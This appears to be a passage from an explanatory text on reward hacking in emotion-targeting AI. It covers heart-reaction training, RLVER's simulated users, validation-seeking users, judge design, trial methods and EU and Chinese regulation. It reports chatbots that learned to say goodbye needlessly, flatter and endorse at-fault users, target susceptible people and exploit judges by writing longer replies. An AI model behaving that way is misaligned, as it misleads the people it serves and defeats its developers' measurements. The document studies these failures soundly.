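
#### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. People often use a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note, so hearts and farewells both tend to come at the end of conversations that went well, and the reward model learned to associate them. This is a causal failure, because saying goodbye earlier does not make a conversation go well.

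The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it repeatedly wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without serving its purpose. They did not see such repetition with the lower weight, although that version already said "bye" almost three times as often as before. Both versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

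The farewells probably account for little of the 28% rise in hearts. If messages with "bye" attract twice as many hearts as the average message, making them two percentage points more common would raise the total by only about 2%. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, while the length of replies hardly changed. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

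Some of these users may have wanted a cheerful tone. But in one comparison, a user said their day was going badly, and the original chatbot expressed sympathy and asked what was on their mind. The reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart offered reassurance and a list of resources but left out the question. A user who wanted to talk might have found that reply less comforting, even if it looked kinder.

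#### What the experiment measured

Helpfulness fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one, by the researchers' figures. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of answers that expert annotators had compared, using a formula in which only the difference between two scores matters:

P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

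The higher weight lowered the average score by 0.25. If the scores follow this formula, experts would prefer an average reply from the original chatbot to one from the higher-weight chatbot about 56% of the time, and to one from the lower-weight chatbot about 52% of the time. The decline is real but smaller than "16%" might suggest.

The reward model for hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it tended to penalise legitimate refusals. The separate rewards for helpfulness and safety were partly meant to counteract these problems.

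Han and colleagues counted reactions and scored replies with other models. They did not ask users how they felt, and they say they don't claim to optimise true satisfaction. The extra hearts are good evidence that more replies pleased someone enough to react. But even with the higher weight, more than 99.8% of messages got no heart, and the experiment gives no information about the moods of the people who read them.

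### Simulated users with an emotion score

Real reactions are rare, and letting a half-trained chatbot practise on distressed people would be risky. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead trained a chatbot with simulated users, which are language models that play people and report emotion scores during training.

Each simulated user has a personality, a situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the chatbot, it writes out how the person would feel about it, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and then writes the person's next message. A conversation lasts at most ten turns and ends early if the score drops to zero. The reward for the whole conversation is

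r = final emotion score ÷ 100

The Tencent researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small openly available model, on 500 scenarios such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. On a benchmark that also uses simulated users, its average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The best version wrote private notes about the user before each reply. Its score on a mathematics test fell slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6.

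Nothing in this loop measures human feeling. By default, one language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in both training and testing, so a trick that raised the emotion score in training would also raise the benchmark score. The emotion score correlated with established measures of empathy when researchers used it only to evaluate models, but they checked this before anyone had trained a chatbot to raise it.

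Wang and colleagues give several reasons to expect less reward hacking than usual. The simulated user derives each change in the score from the person's character, goals and conversation so far, and writes down its reasoning for people to read, whereas an ordinary reward model outputs only a number. The users also vary widely, so a habit that pleases one may not please another. The trained chatbots did not simply write longer replies, which is a common way to exploit a reward.

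These precautions are sensible, but the simulator is still a neural network, and its written reasons may be consistent without matching how a real person would react. Length is also only one possible shortcut. As training went on, the chatbot used more praise and more of what the researchers call "deep empathy". That category includes agreeing with the user's view, so its growth could reflect better understanding, more agreement or both. Versions without private notes tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you".

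The choice of simulated user also had a large effect. Wang and colleagues tried a stricter kind that revealed less about its feelings and accepted the chatbot's approach 33% of the time instead of 52%. When trained with these users, the version with private notes reached only 66.4 on the benchmark. Even when tested with the stricter users, chatbots trained with them did worse than those trained with the easier ones. The researchers suggest that a reserved user gives a chatbot too little feedback to learn from early in training. A developer seeking the best score would therefore have a reason to choose simulated users who are easier to please.

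### Other tests of the trained chatbot

Other researchers have since tested RLVER's chatbots with different judges. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared RLVER with the original Qwen model on three benchmarks. SentientBench uses simulated users and emotion scores. EQBench3 tests emotional intelligence through role-play and the analysis of conversations, and EMPA tests how well empathy fits a particular person.

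| Judge | SentientBench | EQBench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 → 46.5 | 42.5 → 44.2 | 15.4 → 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 → 53.1 | 43.4 → 44.0 | 16.0 → 14.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 → 65.0 | 32.1 → 32.0 | 23.0 → 19.2 |

The gain on SentientBench persisted through all three changes of judge, so the chatbot had not merely learned the quirks of DeepSeek-V3. But the chatbot hardly improved on EQBench3, and it improved on EMPA with only one judge. It seems to have become much better at raising a simulated user's emotion score without becoming much better at empathy as other tests measure it.

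PERM, a different method for training empathy, had nearly the opposite results. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, it raised the EQBench3 score from 42.5 to 49.1 and left the SentientBench score almost unchanged. *Empathy* evidently means different things in different benchmarks. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) applied PERM to the same Qwen model and raised its score on a counselling benchmark from 3.59 to 3.92. The training did not correct the model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

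*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbot with simulated users who manipulated it, escalated arguments or pressed it for unconditional approval. Across 480 conversations with several models, the best RLVER version scored 0.963, compared with 0.761 for the original model of the same size. The RLVER version also detected users' hidden intentions 47% more often, and none of its conversations collapsed.

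The audit also measured how well each chatbot tracked the user's emotional state, separately from how well it improved that state. Tracking did not improve measurably. This could mean that the chatbot learned a manner that raises the score in most situations, whatever the user is feeling. S K and colleagues, whose users were also simulated, warn against drawing conclusions about the chatbot's internal understanding, since it may track emotions in ways that don't show in its replies.

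### Users who want to hear they did nothing wrong

In RLVER, 24.6% of simulated users want to hear that they did nothing wrong, but the chatbot cannot see which users these are. It could try to work out who wants validation and endorse only those users, or it could become readier to endorse everyone. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these happens.

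In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in RLVER's environment several times, changing only the share of users who wanted validation (0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%). They then gave each chatbot 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged 500 of the posters to be at fault and the other 500 not to be. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and did not point out any fault of theirs.

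Endorsement of at-fault posters, as rated by one AI judge, rose by about 3 points for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, and by about 4 points as rated by another. The increase was similar when posters asked the chatbot to be honest and tell them directly if they were wrong. Averaged over the training runs with 25% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked for honesty and 13 points for those who made no request.

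The best evidence for the cause comes from the control runs, which had no validation-seekers. Those chatbots endorsed 34% to 36% of at-fault posters, compared with 34% before training, so learning to please simulated users was not enough to produce the effect. How far training had moved the model from its starting point doesn't explain the effect either, because chatbots that had moved equally far differed according to their mix of users.

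The effect also appeared when Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with another model's rating of the whole conversation's quality. That model was given neither the user's goal nor the emotion score, and its instructions did not mention agreement. A mix of users in which half sought validation still raised endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty by 13 points over a mix with none, compared with 17 points when the emotion score was the reward. The rating model had access to the users' messages, so it probably gave higher ratings to conversations in which they sounded pleased.

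#### A lower bar for everyone

A rise in endorsements could mean that the chatbot had become worse at recognising who was at fault, or that it recognised fault as well as before but sided with the poster on weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations with signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty.

Imagine that the chatbot forms an impression of how blameless each poster is and endorses those above a certain bar. Discrimination, d′, is how far apart its average impressions of the two groups are. The criterion, c, is the height of the bar. If H is the share of not-at-fault posters it endorses and F the share of at-fault posters, then

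d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Before training, the chatbot endorsed 61% of not-at-fault posters and 34% of at-fault ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07.

Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to half lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ slightly, by 0.12, according to the first judge. Applied to the original model, changes of that size would raise endorsement to about 79% for not-at-fault posters and 50% for at-fault posters. If the chatbot had instead stopped telling the groups apart, it could also have endorsed 50% of at-fault posters, but it would then have endorsed only 50% of not-at-fault posters.

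The chatbot had become more likely to tell any poster that they did nothing wrong. This benefits posters who were not at fault, but those who were at fault lose more, particularly if they asked for an honest opinion and now have about an even chance of hearing that they did nothing wrong.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen when the chatbot can't see what a user wants. Suppose that endorsing an at-fault user adds 20 points to the final emotion score if they want validation and takes off 5 if they don't. With a quarter of users wanting it, endorsing everyone changes the average score by

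0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 5 = 1.25

so it pays to endorse them all. With only a tenth, the average falls by 2.5 points. The numbers are made up, and in practice the change is gradual because posts differ.

The real training had similar features. Predictions of a user's goal from their first message were only 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The chatbot also rarely challenged users, so it had few chances to learn that some would have welcomed it. In the training conversations, the chatbot's endorsement of users who wanted to reflect on or analyse their situation rose from 71% to 92%.

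This weakens one of the arguments for RLVER's design. Training on a wide variety of users may prevent a chatbot from exploiting the taste of one kind of person, but the chatbot can still settle on whatever best pleases that mix of users. The same could happen with Meta's hearts, where the people who react most have the most influence on everyone's chatbot.

#### How far the result extends

The increases varied considerably between training runs. When a quarter of users were validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty rose by 13 points in one run and 6 in another. When half were, it rose by 11 and 21 points. In a different model, Llama 3.1, endorsement rose by about 20 points with half validation-seekers, but it also rose by 6 points in one control run.

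AI judges labelled the replies, and two people checked 150 of them. Where the two people agreed, the AI judges matched their labels at least 96% of the time. The posts were single messages in English, and a Reddit majority is only a rough guide to who was at fault. The biggest uncertainty is whether real users would reward endorsement as these simulated ones did.

Zhang and colleagues also tested published chatbots from RLVER and similar projects. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable chatbots endorsed them more often than the original models did. Kardia-R1's endorsement rate was 64%, compared with 30% for its original model. These chatbots differ from their originals in many ways, so the user mix may not have caused the increase. The researchers had predicted that two particular chatbots would show the effect, but only one clearly did.

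Standard benchmarks would not have detected the change. Scores did not rise on one measure of validation, which counted warm replies even if they included criticism of what the poster had done. The Qwen chatbots stayed within about 4 points of their original scores on a common sycophancy test, and results on EQBench3 did not depend on the share of validation-seekers. A developer could have run all these tests and concluded that training had made the chatbot kinder with no downside.

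### When the chatbot can tell who wants validation

The results changed when Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, either in the chatbot's instructions or in the user's first message. The chatbot then endorsed at least 96% of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. Its endorsement rate for at-fault posters with other goals was 5 to 33 percentage points lower than the original model's, depending on the run and the judge.

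A person who wants the truth is better off with this chatbot than with one that has become more willing to endorse everyone, but a person who wants validation gets it almost regardless of what they did. The chatbot did not get better in either case at matching its endorsements to whether the person was at fault.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Marcus Williams and colleagues (2025) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a chatbot trained on user feedback learns to target susceptible users when it can detect the traits that set them apart. Such a chatbot could behave well with most people, so the problem might barely show up in a test that averages over all users. If 2% of users are susceptible and the chatbot misleads all of them and no one else, the average rate is only 2%.

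Few real users say that they want validation, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might infer it, and one that listens to a person's voice might detect that they are lonely or upset. Better emotion recognition could therefore make it easier to target these users. It would also help a chatbot work out what support someone needs, so the outcome depends on which behaviour the chatbot is rewarded for.

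### Rewards that are harder to exploit

Developers have some control over how easily a chatbot can exploit its reward. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs while training a companion chatbot with 32 billion parameters at the company NatureSelect. The reward models scored how empathetic and how human the chatbot's replies seemed, and none of them measured users' feelings.

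The first comparison was between two kinds of empathy judge. One gave each reply a single numerical score, while the other wrote out reasoning about the user and then decided whether the chatbot's reply was better than a reference answer. On a fixed test set, the numerical judge was right 98% of the time and the reasoning judge 93%. On examples from an unfamiliar source, their accuracy was 78% and 69%, respectively.

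In training, however, the chatbot quickly learned to raise its score from the numerical judge by writing longer and longer replies, until they reached the maximum length. The judge had learned to favour length because the better answers in its training data were usually longer. With the reasoning judge, the reward rose steadily without this problem. As in the earlier over-optimisation experiment with story-writing models, a judge's accuracy on fixed examples was a poor guide to how it would perform as a reward.

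The Echo-N1 team then tried two ways to improve the numerical judge. They first had it compare each reply with a good reference answer instead of scoring the reply alone. This delayed the length problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. They also replaced its estimated probability of beating the reference with a yes-or-no reward:

r = 1 if the reply is more likely to be the better one, and 0 otherwise

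A reply that already wins then gains nothing from a higher score from the judge. This delayed the problem further, but even with both changes, training still rewarded the chatbot for finding replies that made the judge wrongly answer "yes".

A judge that assessed whether language sounded human had a different weakness. One version was given only the chatbot's reply, and another was also given the conversation. The reply-only version was right on about 91% of a set of deliberately difficult examples, compared with about 31% for the other. Yet it was useless for training, because the chatbot learned to produce natural-sounding replies that made no sense in context. Training with the version that included the conversation gave replies a better balance between sounding natural and being coherent.

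A judge model can also learn to exploit its own reward. When the team trained the empathy judge only to reach the right verdict, its reward soon levelled off and its accuracy on new examples then fell. The team prevented this by multiplying the reward for a right verdict by a score for the quality of the judge's reasoning. A lucky guess with poor reasoning then received little reward, and a wrong verdict received none, however good the reasoning.

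Huang and colleagues used a reward in which a model sets, at each turn of a conversation, the weight given to understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward. The model was trained partly on 2,800 pairs of replies that human annotators had compared. When this reward replaced RLVER's emotion score, the chatbot's EQBench3 score rose from 44 to 56 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, from 44 to 60 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 32 to 38 with GPT-5.5. Improvement on a benchmark that wasn't used in training is more convincing than a higher reward. However, the annotators judged other people's conversations, and may not have preferred the same replies as the people who needed them.

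Echo-N1's own results are harder to assess. In 30 difficult simulated conversations, the original model never met the researchers' standard for success, while the trained chatbot met it 14 times. But Gemini 2.5 Pro judged those conversations, and it had also written reference answers for the chatbot's training and examples for the empathy judge. The chatbot may have become better company, or it may have learned to produce replies that Gemini rates highly. Finding out would require asking the people who talk to it.

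## How to test and limit the separation

A randomised trial could show whether a loop that improves a reading also improves the feeling. Suppose a company has built a music generator that learns which pieces lower a listener's skin conductance. It reports the result as a "calm" reading, which rises as conductance falls. Researchers recruit people who want help relaxing and assign them at random to three groups:

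- The *optimising* group hears music that the generator adapts to each listener's own readings.
- The *yoked* group hears music driven by someone else's readings. Each person gets the exact pieces that the generator composed for a partner in the optimising group.
- The *fixed* group hears pieces that the generator composed before it had data from any listener.

Everyone wears the same sensor and listens for twenty minutes on three evenings a week, for four weeks. Nobody sees the reading, because seeing the word "calm" on a display might itself calm some people. After one randomly chosen piece in each session, listeners use the researchers' own app to rate how calm they feel, from 0 to 100. The generator never receives these ratings. Listeners give another rating the next morning, and one more a month after the last session.

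The main comparison is between the optimising group and the fixed group:

| What happened | Calm reading in the optimising group | Reported calm in the optimising group |
|---|---|---|
| The feeling improved with the reading | Higher | Higher |
| The reading moved alone | Higher | Much the same |
| The feeling got worse | Higher | Lower |

If the optimising group's reading is no higher than the fixed group's, the generator has failed to optimise it, and the trial can't test for separation.

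The yoked group helps explain a rise in the reading, but it does not remove direct effects, many of which affect nearly everyone. If the generator produces a slow pulse that people breathe along with, the yoked listeners' readings will rise almost as much as their partners'. If only the optimising group's readings rise, the music is acting on something particular to each listener. That could be a melody that reminds her of home or a quirk of her sweat glands, and her ratings would help show which.

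A loop may also help at first and later produce misleading readings. Suppose that in the first week the optimising group is ahead of the fixed group by 0.4 standard deviations on the reading and 0.2 on reported calm, and that in the fourth week it is ahead by 1.2 and 0.2. Its lead on the reading has tripled with no further gain in reported calm. To compare the weeks, the researchers have to score every recording with the same version of the recogniser, even if the company keeps updating the one inside the loop.

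A chatbot trained on pooled reactions doesn't adapt to each user's own reactions, so the test can be simpler and doesn't need yoked controls. The company can randomly assign users to the version from before or after that training. Meta already ran this comparison using heart reactions, and would only have had to ask some of the users how they felt.

### How many people the trial needs

To compare the averages of two groups, the researchers need roughly

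n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people in each group. Here d is the smallest difference they want to detect, in standard deviations. The constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

Lench and colleagues found differences of about half a standard deviation between deliberately produced emotions. Two kinds of relaxing music probably differ less, so 0.3 standard deviations is a reasonable guess. That is 6 points on the 100-point scale if ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The formula gives 175 people per group.

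To conclude that the reading moved alone, the researchers must also show that the feeling barely changed. A non-significant result in a small trial doesn't show this. They need an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out a difference of 0.3 in either direction. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of success requires

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 191

people per group, or 573 in all. If 15% drop out, the researchers have to recruit about 675. They could manage with a quarter fewer by adjusting for how calm people were before the trial, provided those first ratings have a correlation of about 0.5 with the later ones.

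This is a large trial for this field. The game by Liu and colleagues that reduced reported anxiety had nine players. But the trial is small for a company with millions of users, and the question takes a few seconds to answer.

### Measures the system cannot learn to please

The trial depends on self-report because only the listener knows how calm she is. Her answer is a useful check only as long as the system isn't rewarded for it. If the company rewarded the generator for high ratings, the generator might learn to play a cheerful piece just before the question. A chatbot might learn to say that it hopes the user feels better now, and polite users would agree.

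Developers can cause a milder version of the problem themselves, even if the software never receives a rating. Suppose they test 20 versions of the generator, have 200 people rate each one, and release the version with the best average. Each average has a random error of about 0.07 standard deviations. If all 20 versions are equally good, the winner will still look about 0.13 standard deviations better than it is. A new group of listeners would give a fair estimate, but only if the developers don't also use that group to choose a version.

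Rotating the measures reduces what a system can gain by exploiting any one of them. Each week's questions could come from a larger bank, with some about tension, some about pleasantness and some asking for a description in the listener's own words. A system that has learned to get people to say "calm" would gain little from a question about tight shoulders. However, a system could still skew the answers to any question asked straight after the music by making the ending cheerful.

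Asking the next morning avoids that trick, but people forget, and a bad night or a good breakfast also affects their answers. If the difference between the groups has halved by then, the trial needs four times as many people to detect it, or about 700 per group.

Behavioural measures are harder to distort. For a system meant to help people sleep, researchers can record how long they sleep. For fear, they can measure how close someone will go to a spider, as researchers plan to do in the follow-up trial of decoded neurofeedback. But behaviour has many causes besides emotion, and some behaviours are poor measures of it. For example, how often people return to an app is weak evidence of their mood, and a company usually has its own reasons to increase it. Researchers should decide before the trial which measure takes priority if the results conflict, or they may be tempted to favour the one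 with the best result.

### When a second sensor helps

A designer might hope to prevent the separation by adding another sensor. Suppose two sensors respond equally to the feeling but have different direct effects:

R₁ = F + D₁

R₂ = F + D₂

Averaging them keeps all of F. D₁ and D₂ partly cancel if they are unrelated, but not if the same stimuli produce both. The table applies this to the earlier calculation, in which a system picks the best of 100 stimuli and direct effects vary three times as much as effects on the feeling.

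| Sensors averaged | Correlation between their direct effects | Gain in feeling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.82 |

A second sensor adds almost nothing if the same things directly affect its readings in nearly the same way. A chest electrode and a pulse sensor on the finger both record heart-rate variability, so slow breathing changes both readings. Signals from quite different organs can also change together. The explosion in Argasiński's crash scene changed skin conductance, heart rate and heart-rate variability without reliably changing how aroused people said they felt. A recogniser that relied on agreement between those three signals would have produced a very high-confidence estimate that might have been wrong.

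Whether a system can directly change two sensors' readings at once depends on what it controls. Skin conductance is a useful addition to pupil size if the system can dim the screen, because a dim screen doesn't make people sweat. It is much less useful if the system can make sudden noises, which affect both. Designers can test this by dimming the screen, changing the music's tempo or pacing people's breathing in otherwise dull conditions, and recording which signals change together.

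Breathing belts, light meters and motion sensors are some of the most useful sensors, even though they don't measure emotion. Each records one of the direct routes, so a recogniser can work out how much of a change came by that route.

### Design limits and what they cost

The simplest way to limit the separation is to use a small, fixed set of stimuli. Fifty people can rate 36 three-minute songs in 90 hours of listening in total, after which the designers know how each song usually makes people feel. However, a listener never gets music written for her, and she may like none of the 36 songs. Ratings of single songs also don't measure the effects of their order, such as the stress that van der Zwaag suspected abrupt switches caused.

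A cap on optimisation lets the generator create new pieces but limits how hard the system searches among them. The system could pick the best of 10 pieces instead of the best of 100. Where direct effects vary as much as effects on the feeling, this reduces the improvement in the feeling from 1.77 to 1.09. That is a large loss if the reading would have remained a good guide, but it is worth accepting if a harder search would have found mostly songs that slow the breathing without calming anyone. Nobody can tell in advance where the cap should be for a given signal, so it is sensible to raise it in steps and stop when the independent measure stops improving.

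The company can also retrain the recogniser on stimuli that the system has chosen, using new reports of how people felt. This corrects the errors that the system has been exploiting. But the corrected recogniser will have other errors that the system can start exploiting, so one round is unlikely to be enough. Every round needs new listeners, some of whom will hear music that doesn't have the intended effect.

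If designers know about a particular direct effect, they can subtract it from the reward, such as the estimated change in the reading caused by tempo alone. In the best case, they remove D entirely and the system selects on F alone. When direct effects are three times as variable as effects on the feeling, the feeling then improves by 2.51 instead of 0.79.

As with slow breathing, the penalty can also throw away a real benefit. If each unit of D improves the feeling by c units, selecting on the uncorrected reading gives an improvement of

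2.508 × (1 + 9c) ÷ √10

This exceeds 2.51 once c is above about 0.24. A designer should therefore penalise screen brightness, which probably does not improve the feeling, but be much more careful about penalising slow breathing. A penalty also does not limit direct effects that nobody has noticed.

### Asking people about the system's favourites

Designers can look for unnoticed errors before release by having the system show them what it would choose. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this called ReQueST, which was meant for agents that drive cars or find their way around a map.

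ReQueST first learns from recordings how the environment works, so that it can generate imaginary behaviour. It generates four kinds: what the reward model scores highest, what it scores lowest, what several copies of the model score differently, and what is unlike anything labelled so far. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The reward model learns from the labels, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. An agent acts on the reward only after that.

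The highest-scoring examples are there to catch reward hacking. If the model gives its top score to something bad, the user finds out before any agent does it. Each example maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where τ is a sequence of behaviour, J measures how well it fits the kind the method is looking for, and p is how plausible it is. A small λ allows strange examples, and a large one keeps them realistic.

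In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a map without entering a trap. It trained in one corner, far from the trap, and then started from the opposite corner, close to it. With ReQueST, the reward model recognised every unsafe position and the agent never entered the trap. With the usual methods, which collected feedback only on places the agent had visited, the agent entered the trap 75% of the time. Their reward model also gave high ratings to continuing past the goal in the same direction. An emotion recogniser makes a similar mistake if it treats ever lower skin conductance as ever deeper calm.

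Reddy and colleagues chose the task because ordinary training would miss the trap. Strange examples were essential there, but realistic ones worked best in a car-racing game. The users in these tests were also simulated and always gave the right label. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used the method with labels from human contractors, on a task that involved collecting objects in a simulated 3D world. They reported about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as with standard reinforcement learning.

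To apply the method to the music generator, researchers would ask volunteers to listen to the pieces with the highest calm readings and report how they felt. Unlike the user in the driving game, who only watches an imaginary crash, the volunteers have to hear a piece to judge it. They would bear any ill effects, so the researchers would need to limit things like volume. Listeners also disagree far more than simulated users do, so each piece would need many listeners.

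### Correcting for who reacts

Another difficulty for chatbot developers is that most users never react. Treating every message without a heart as a failure would penalise replies that people liked but didn't react to. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a correction in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They give the example that people often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation.

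Their method, ImplicitRM, treats a reaction as the product of two hidden yes-or-no quantities, whether the user liked the reply and whether the user was disposed to react. It trains one model to predict each. If p is the chance that the user liked a reply and t is the chance that they would react to one they liked, then

P(liked | no reaction) = p(1 − t) ÷ (1 − pt)

Suppose p, the chance that a person liked a reply, is 60%. If people react to 80% of such replies when they like them, the lack of a reaction lowers that chance to 23%. If they react to only 1%, it stays at almost 60%. ImplicitRM uses these probabilities instead of counting every reply without a reaction as not liked.

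The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets with known ratings. To imitate missing reactions, they simulated a reaction to only some of the replies with positive ratings. On a dataset about safety, ImplicitRM explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% for a model that treated silence as dislike. On a dataset about helpfulness, ImplicitRM explained 31% and the other model 12%. A chatbot trained with the safety model also scored higher on three safety tests.

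These are useful gains, but the reactions were simulated, and p and t may be harder to separate in real ones. The data contain only the product of p and t. If 60% of users like a reply and 20% of those react, it gets as many hearts as a reply that 30% like and 40% of those react to. The method has to use patterns across many replies to tell them apart, and its mathematical guarantee holds only if it estimates the hidden probabilities correctly. It also estimates t from the conversation rather than the person, so it wouldn't by itself stop enthusiastic users from having more influence than reserved ones.

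ImplicitRM assumes that every reaction reflects a real preference. This leaves out the problem with Meta's farewells, where people may have tapped a heart just to be friendly. Even a perfect correction would recover what users liked, which is not always what improved their mood.

### What the law covers

Few of these checks are compulsory. The table shows which parts of an emotion-adaptive system the European Union and China regulate, as of December 2026.

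| Rule | Sensing | Accuracy | What the system optimises | Text or emoji reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban at work and in education | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU duty to inform people | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | No |
| EU ban on manipulation | No | No | Only if it leads to serious harm | Yes |
| China's rules on human-like services | In part | No | In part | Text yes, emoji unclear |

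#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples, such as a smartwatch that infers moods from heart rate and a game system that infers frustration from players' faces. Tiredness and pain don't count, because the Act treats them as physical states.

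Only observing an expression doesn't count either. According to the draft, a broadcaster may track how often its presenters smile, as long as nobody uses the smiles to infer emotions. This could leave a gap for systems that optimise a signal without naming a feeling. A company that rewards a robot for "happiness" measured by smiles is clearly covered, but one that says it just wants more smiles might argue that its robot infers nothing. Someone could argue the same about the music player of Janssen and colleagues, which has a "physiological goal state", although its purpose was to change mood.

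The Act bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the ban protects workers but not customers, so a call centre may track callers' anger. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists a call centre tracking its own staff's anger by webcam or voice as a banned example. The Commission interprets the ban as limited to biometric data, so it doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text. But HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* includes keystrokes, meaning the rhythm of someone's typing, among the data that employers may not use. An employer who installed a mood-reading music player like the one at Philips would probably break this rule today.

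Elsewhere, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell people about it since 2 August 2026. A pop-up before a computer game starts is enough, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Act doesn't require the notice to give the system's purpose, though data-protection law may. A player could therefore learn from the notice that the game is monitoring her emotions, but not that it is designed to frighten her.

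The Act treats all emotion recognition that it does not ban as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. It also requires those that keep learning after release to limit the risk of biased outputs influencing their later inputs. This second requirement is the closest the Act comes to addressing a loop whose outputs make its own readings misleading. The general duty to manage risks could also lead a provider to examine what its system optimises. But a provider might satisfy the accuracy requirement with a figure measured on fixed recordings, which is a poor guide to accuracy inside a loop.

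Providers also do not face these duties until 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The amendment that postponed them, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports. Its new bans, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, concern sexual images, not emotion. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and it published those on high-risk systems in May as a draft. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

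A chatbot that learns from typed words and heart reactions mostly falls outside these rules. The draft guidelines do not mention emoji reactions, but they exclude social media activity from a neighbouring category of biometric system, and a heart reaction is much closer to that than to a biometric signal such as a heartbeat. They also state that the Act doesn't specifically class language-based companions as high-risk, though a companion that infers emotions from voice or video calls could be. A voice assistant that responds to tone could therefore face strict duties that don't apply to a text chatbot trained to win heart reactions, even if the chatbot has learned to flatter its users.

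The Act's ban on manipulation applies whatever data a system uses. It covers subliminal and manipulative techniques that "materially distort user behavior" (eucrim, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*) and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A music player that lowers skin conductance without calming anyone has not distorted anyone's behaviour. A chatbot that tells people they did nothing wrong may influence what they do next, but it would be hard to prove that this caused significant harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that other laws, particularly on data protection, may still apply to a system that the Act doesn't ban.

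#### China

China regulates the relationship between the user and the service. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) came into force on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction, whether by text, images, audio or video. They therefore cover a text companion even if it has no sensors, but probably not a music player that reads skin conductance, because the player doesn't imitate a person.

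It was unclear whether the December 2025 draft would apply only to companions or to almost every chatbot, a question the Carnegie Endowment (2026) raised. The final text excludes customer service, work assistants, education and similar services if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. General chatbots are still a difficult case because many people use the same one for work and for comfort.

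Unlike the EU's definition of emotion recognition, the Measures address a service's purpose. Providers may not make it their goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. They also may not pander to users so much that it causes emotional dependence or addiction and damages users' real relationships. This could apply to a companion that learns to agree with everything, but the wording seems to require the harm as well as the pandering. A company that rewards hearts could also say its goal is satisfaction, which the Measures don't forbid.

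Providers must respond with calming content when they find a user in an extreme emotional state, and step in if the user's life is at risk. They therefore need some way to recognise emotions, but the Measures set no accuracy standard for it. Providers must assess a service's safety before launching it, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers training data, complaints, time spent on the service and the handling of emergencies. It doesn't specifically require evidence that users feel better.

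The Measures do not mention emoji reactions, but a heart is presumably part of the user's interaction data. Providers need separate consent to train on interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information. A company that trained a reward model on hearts would also be using the conversations around them, some of which will be about illness or grief.

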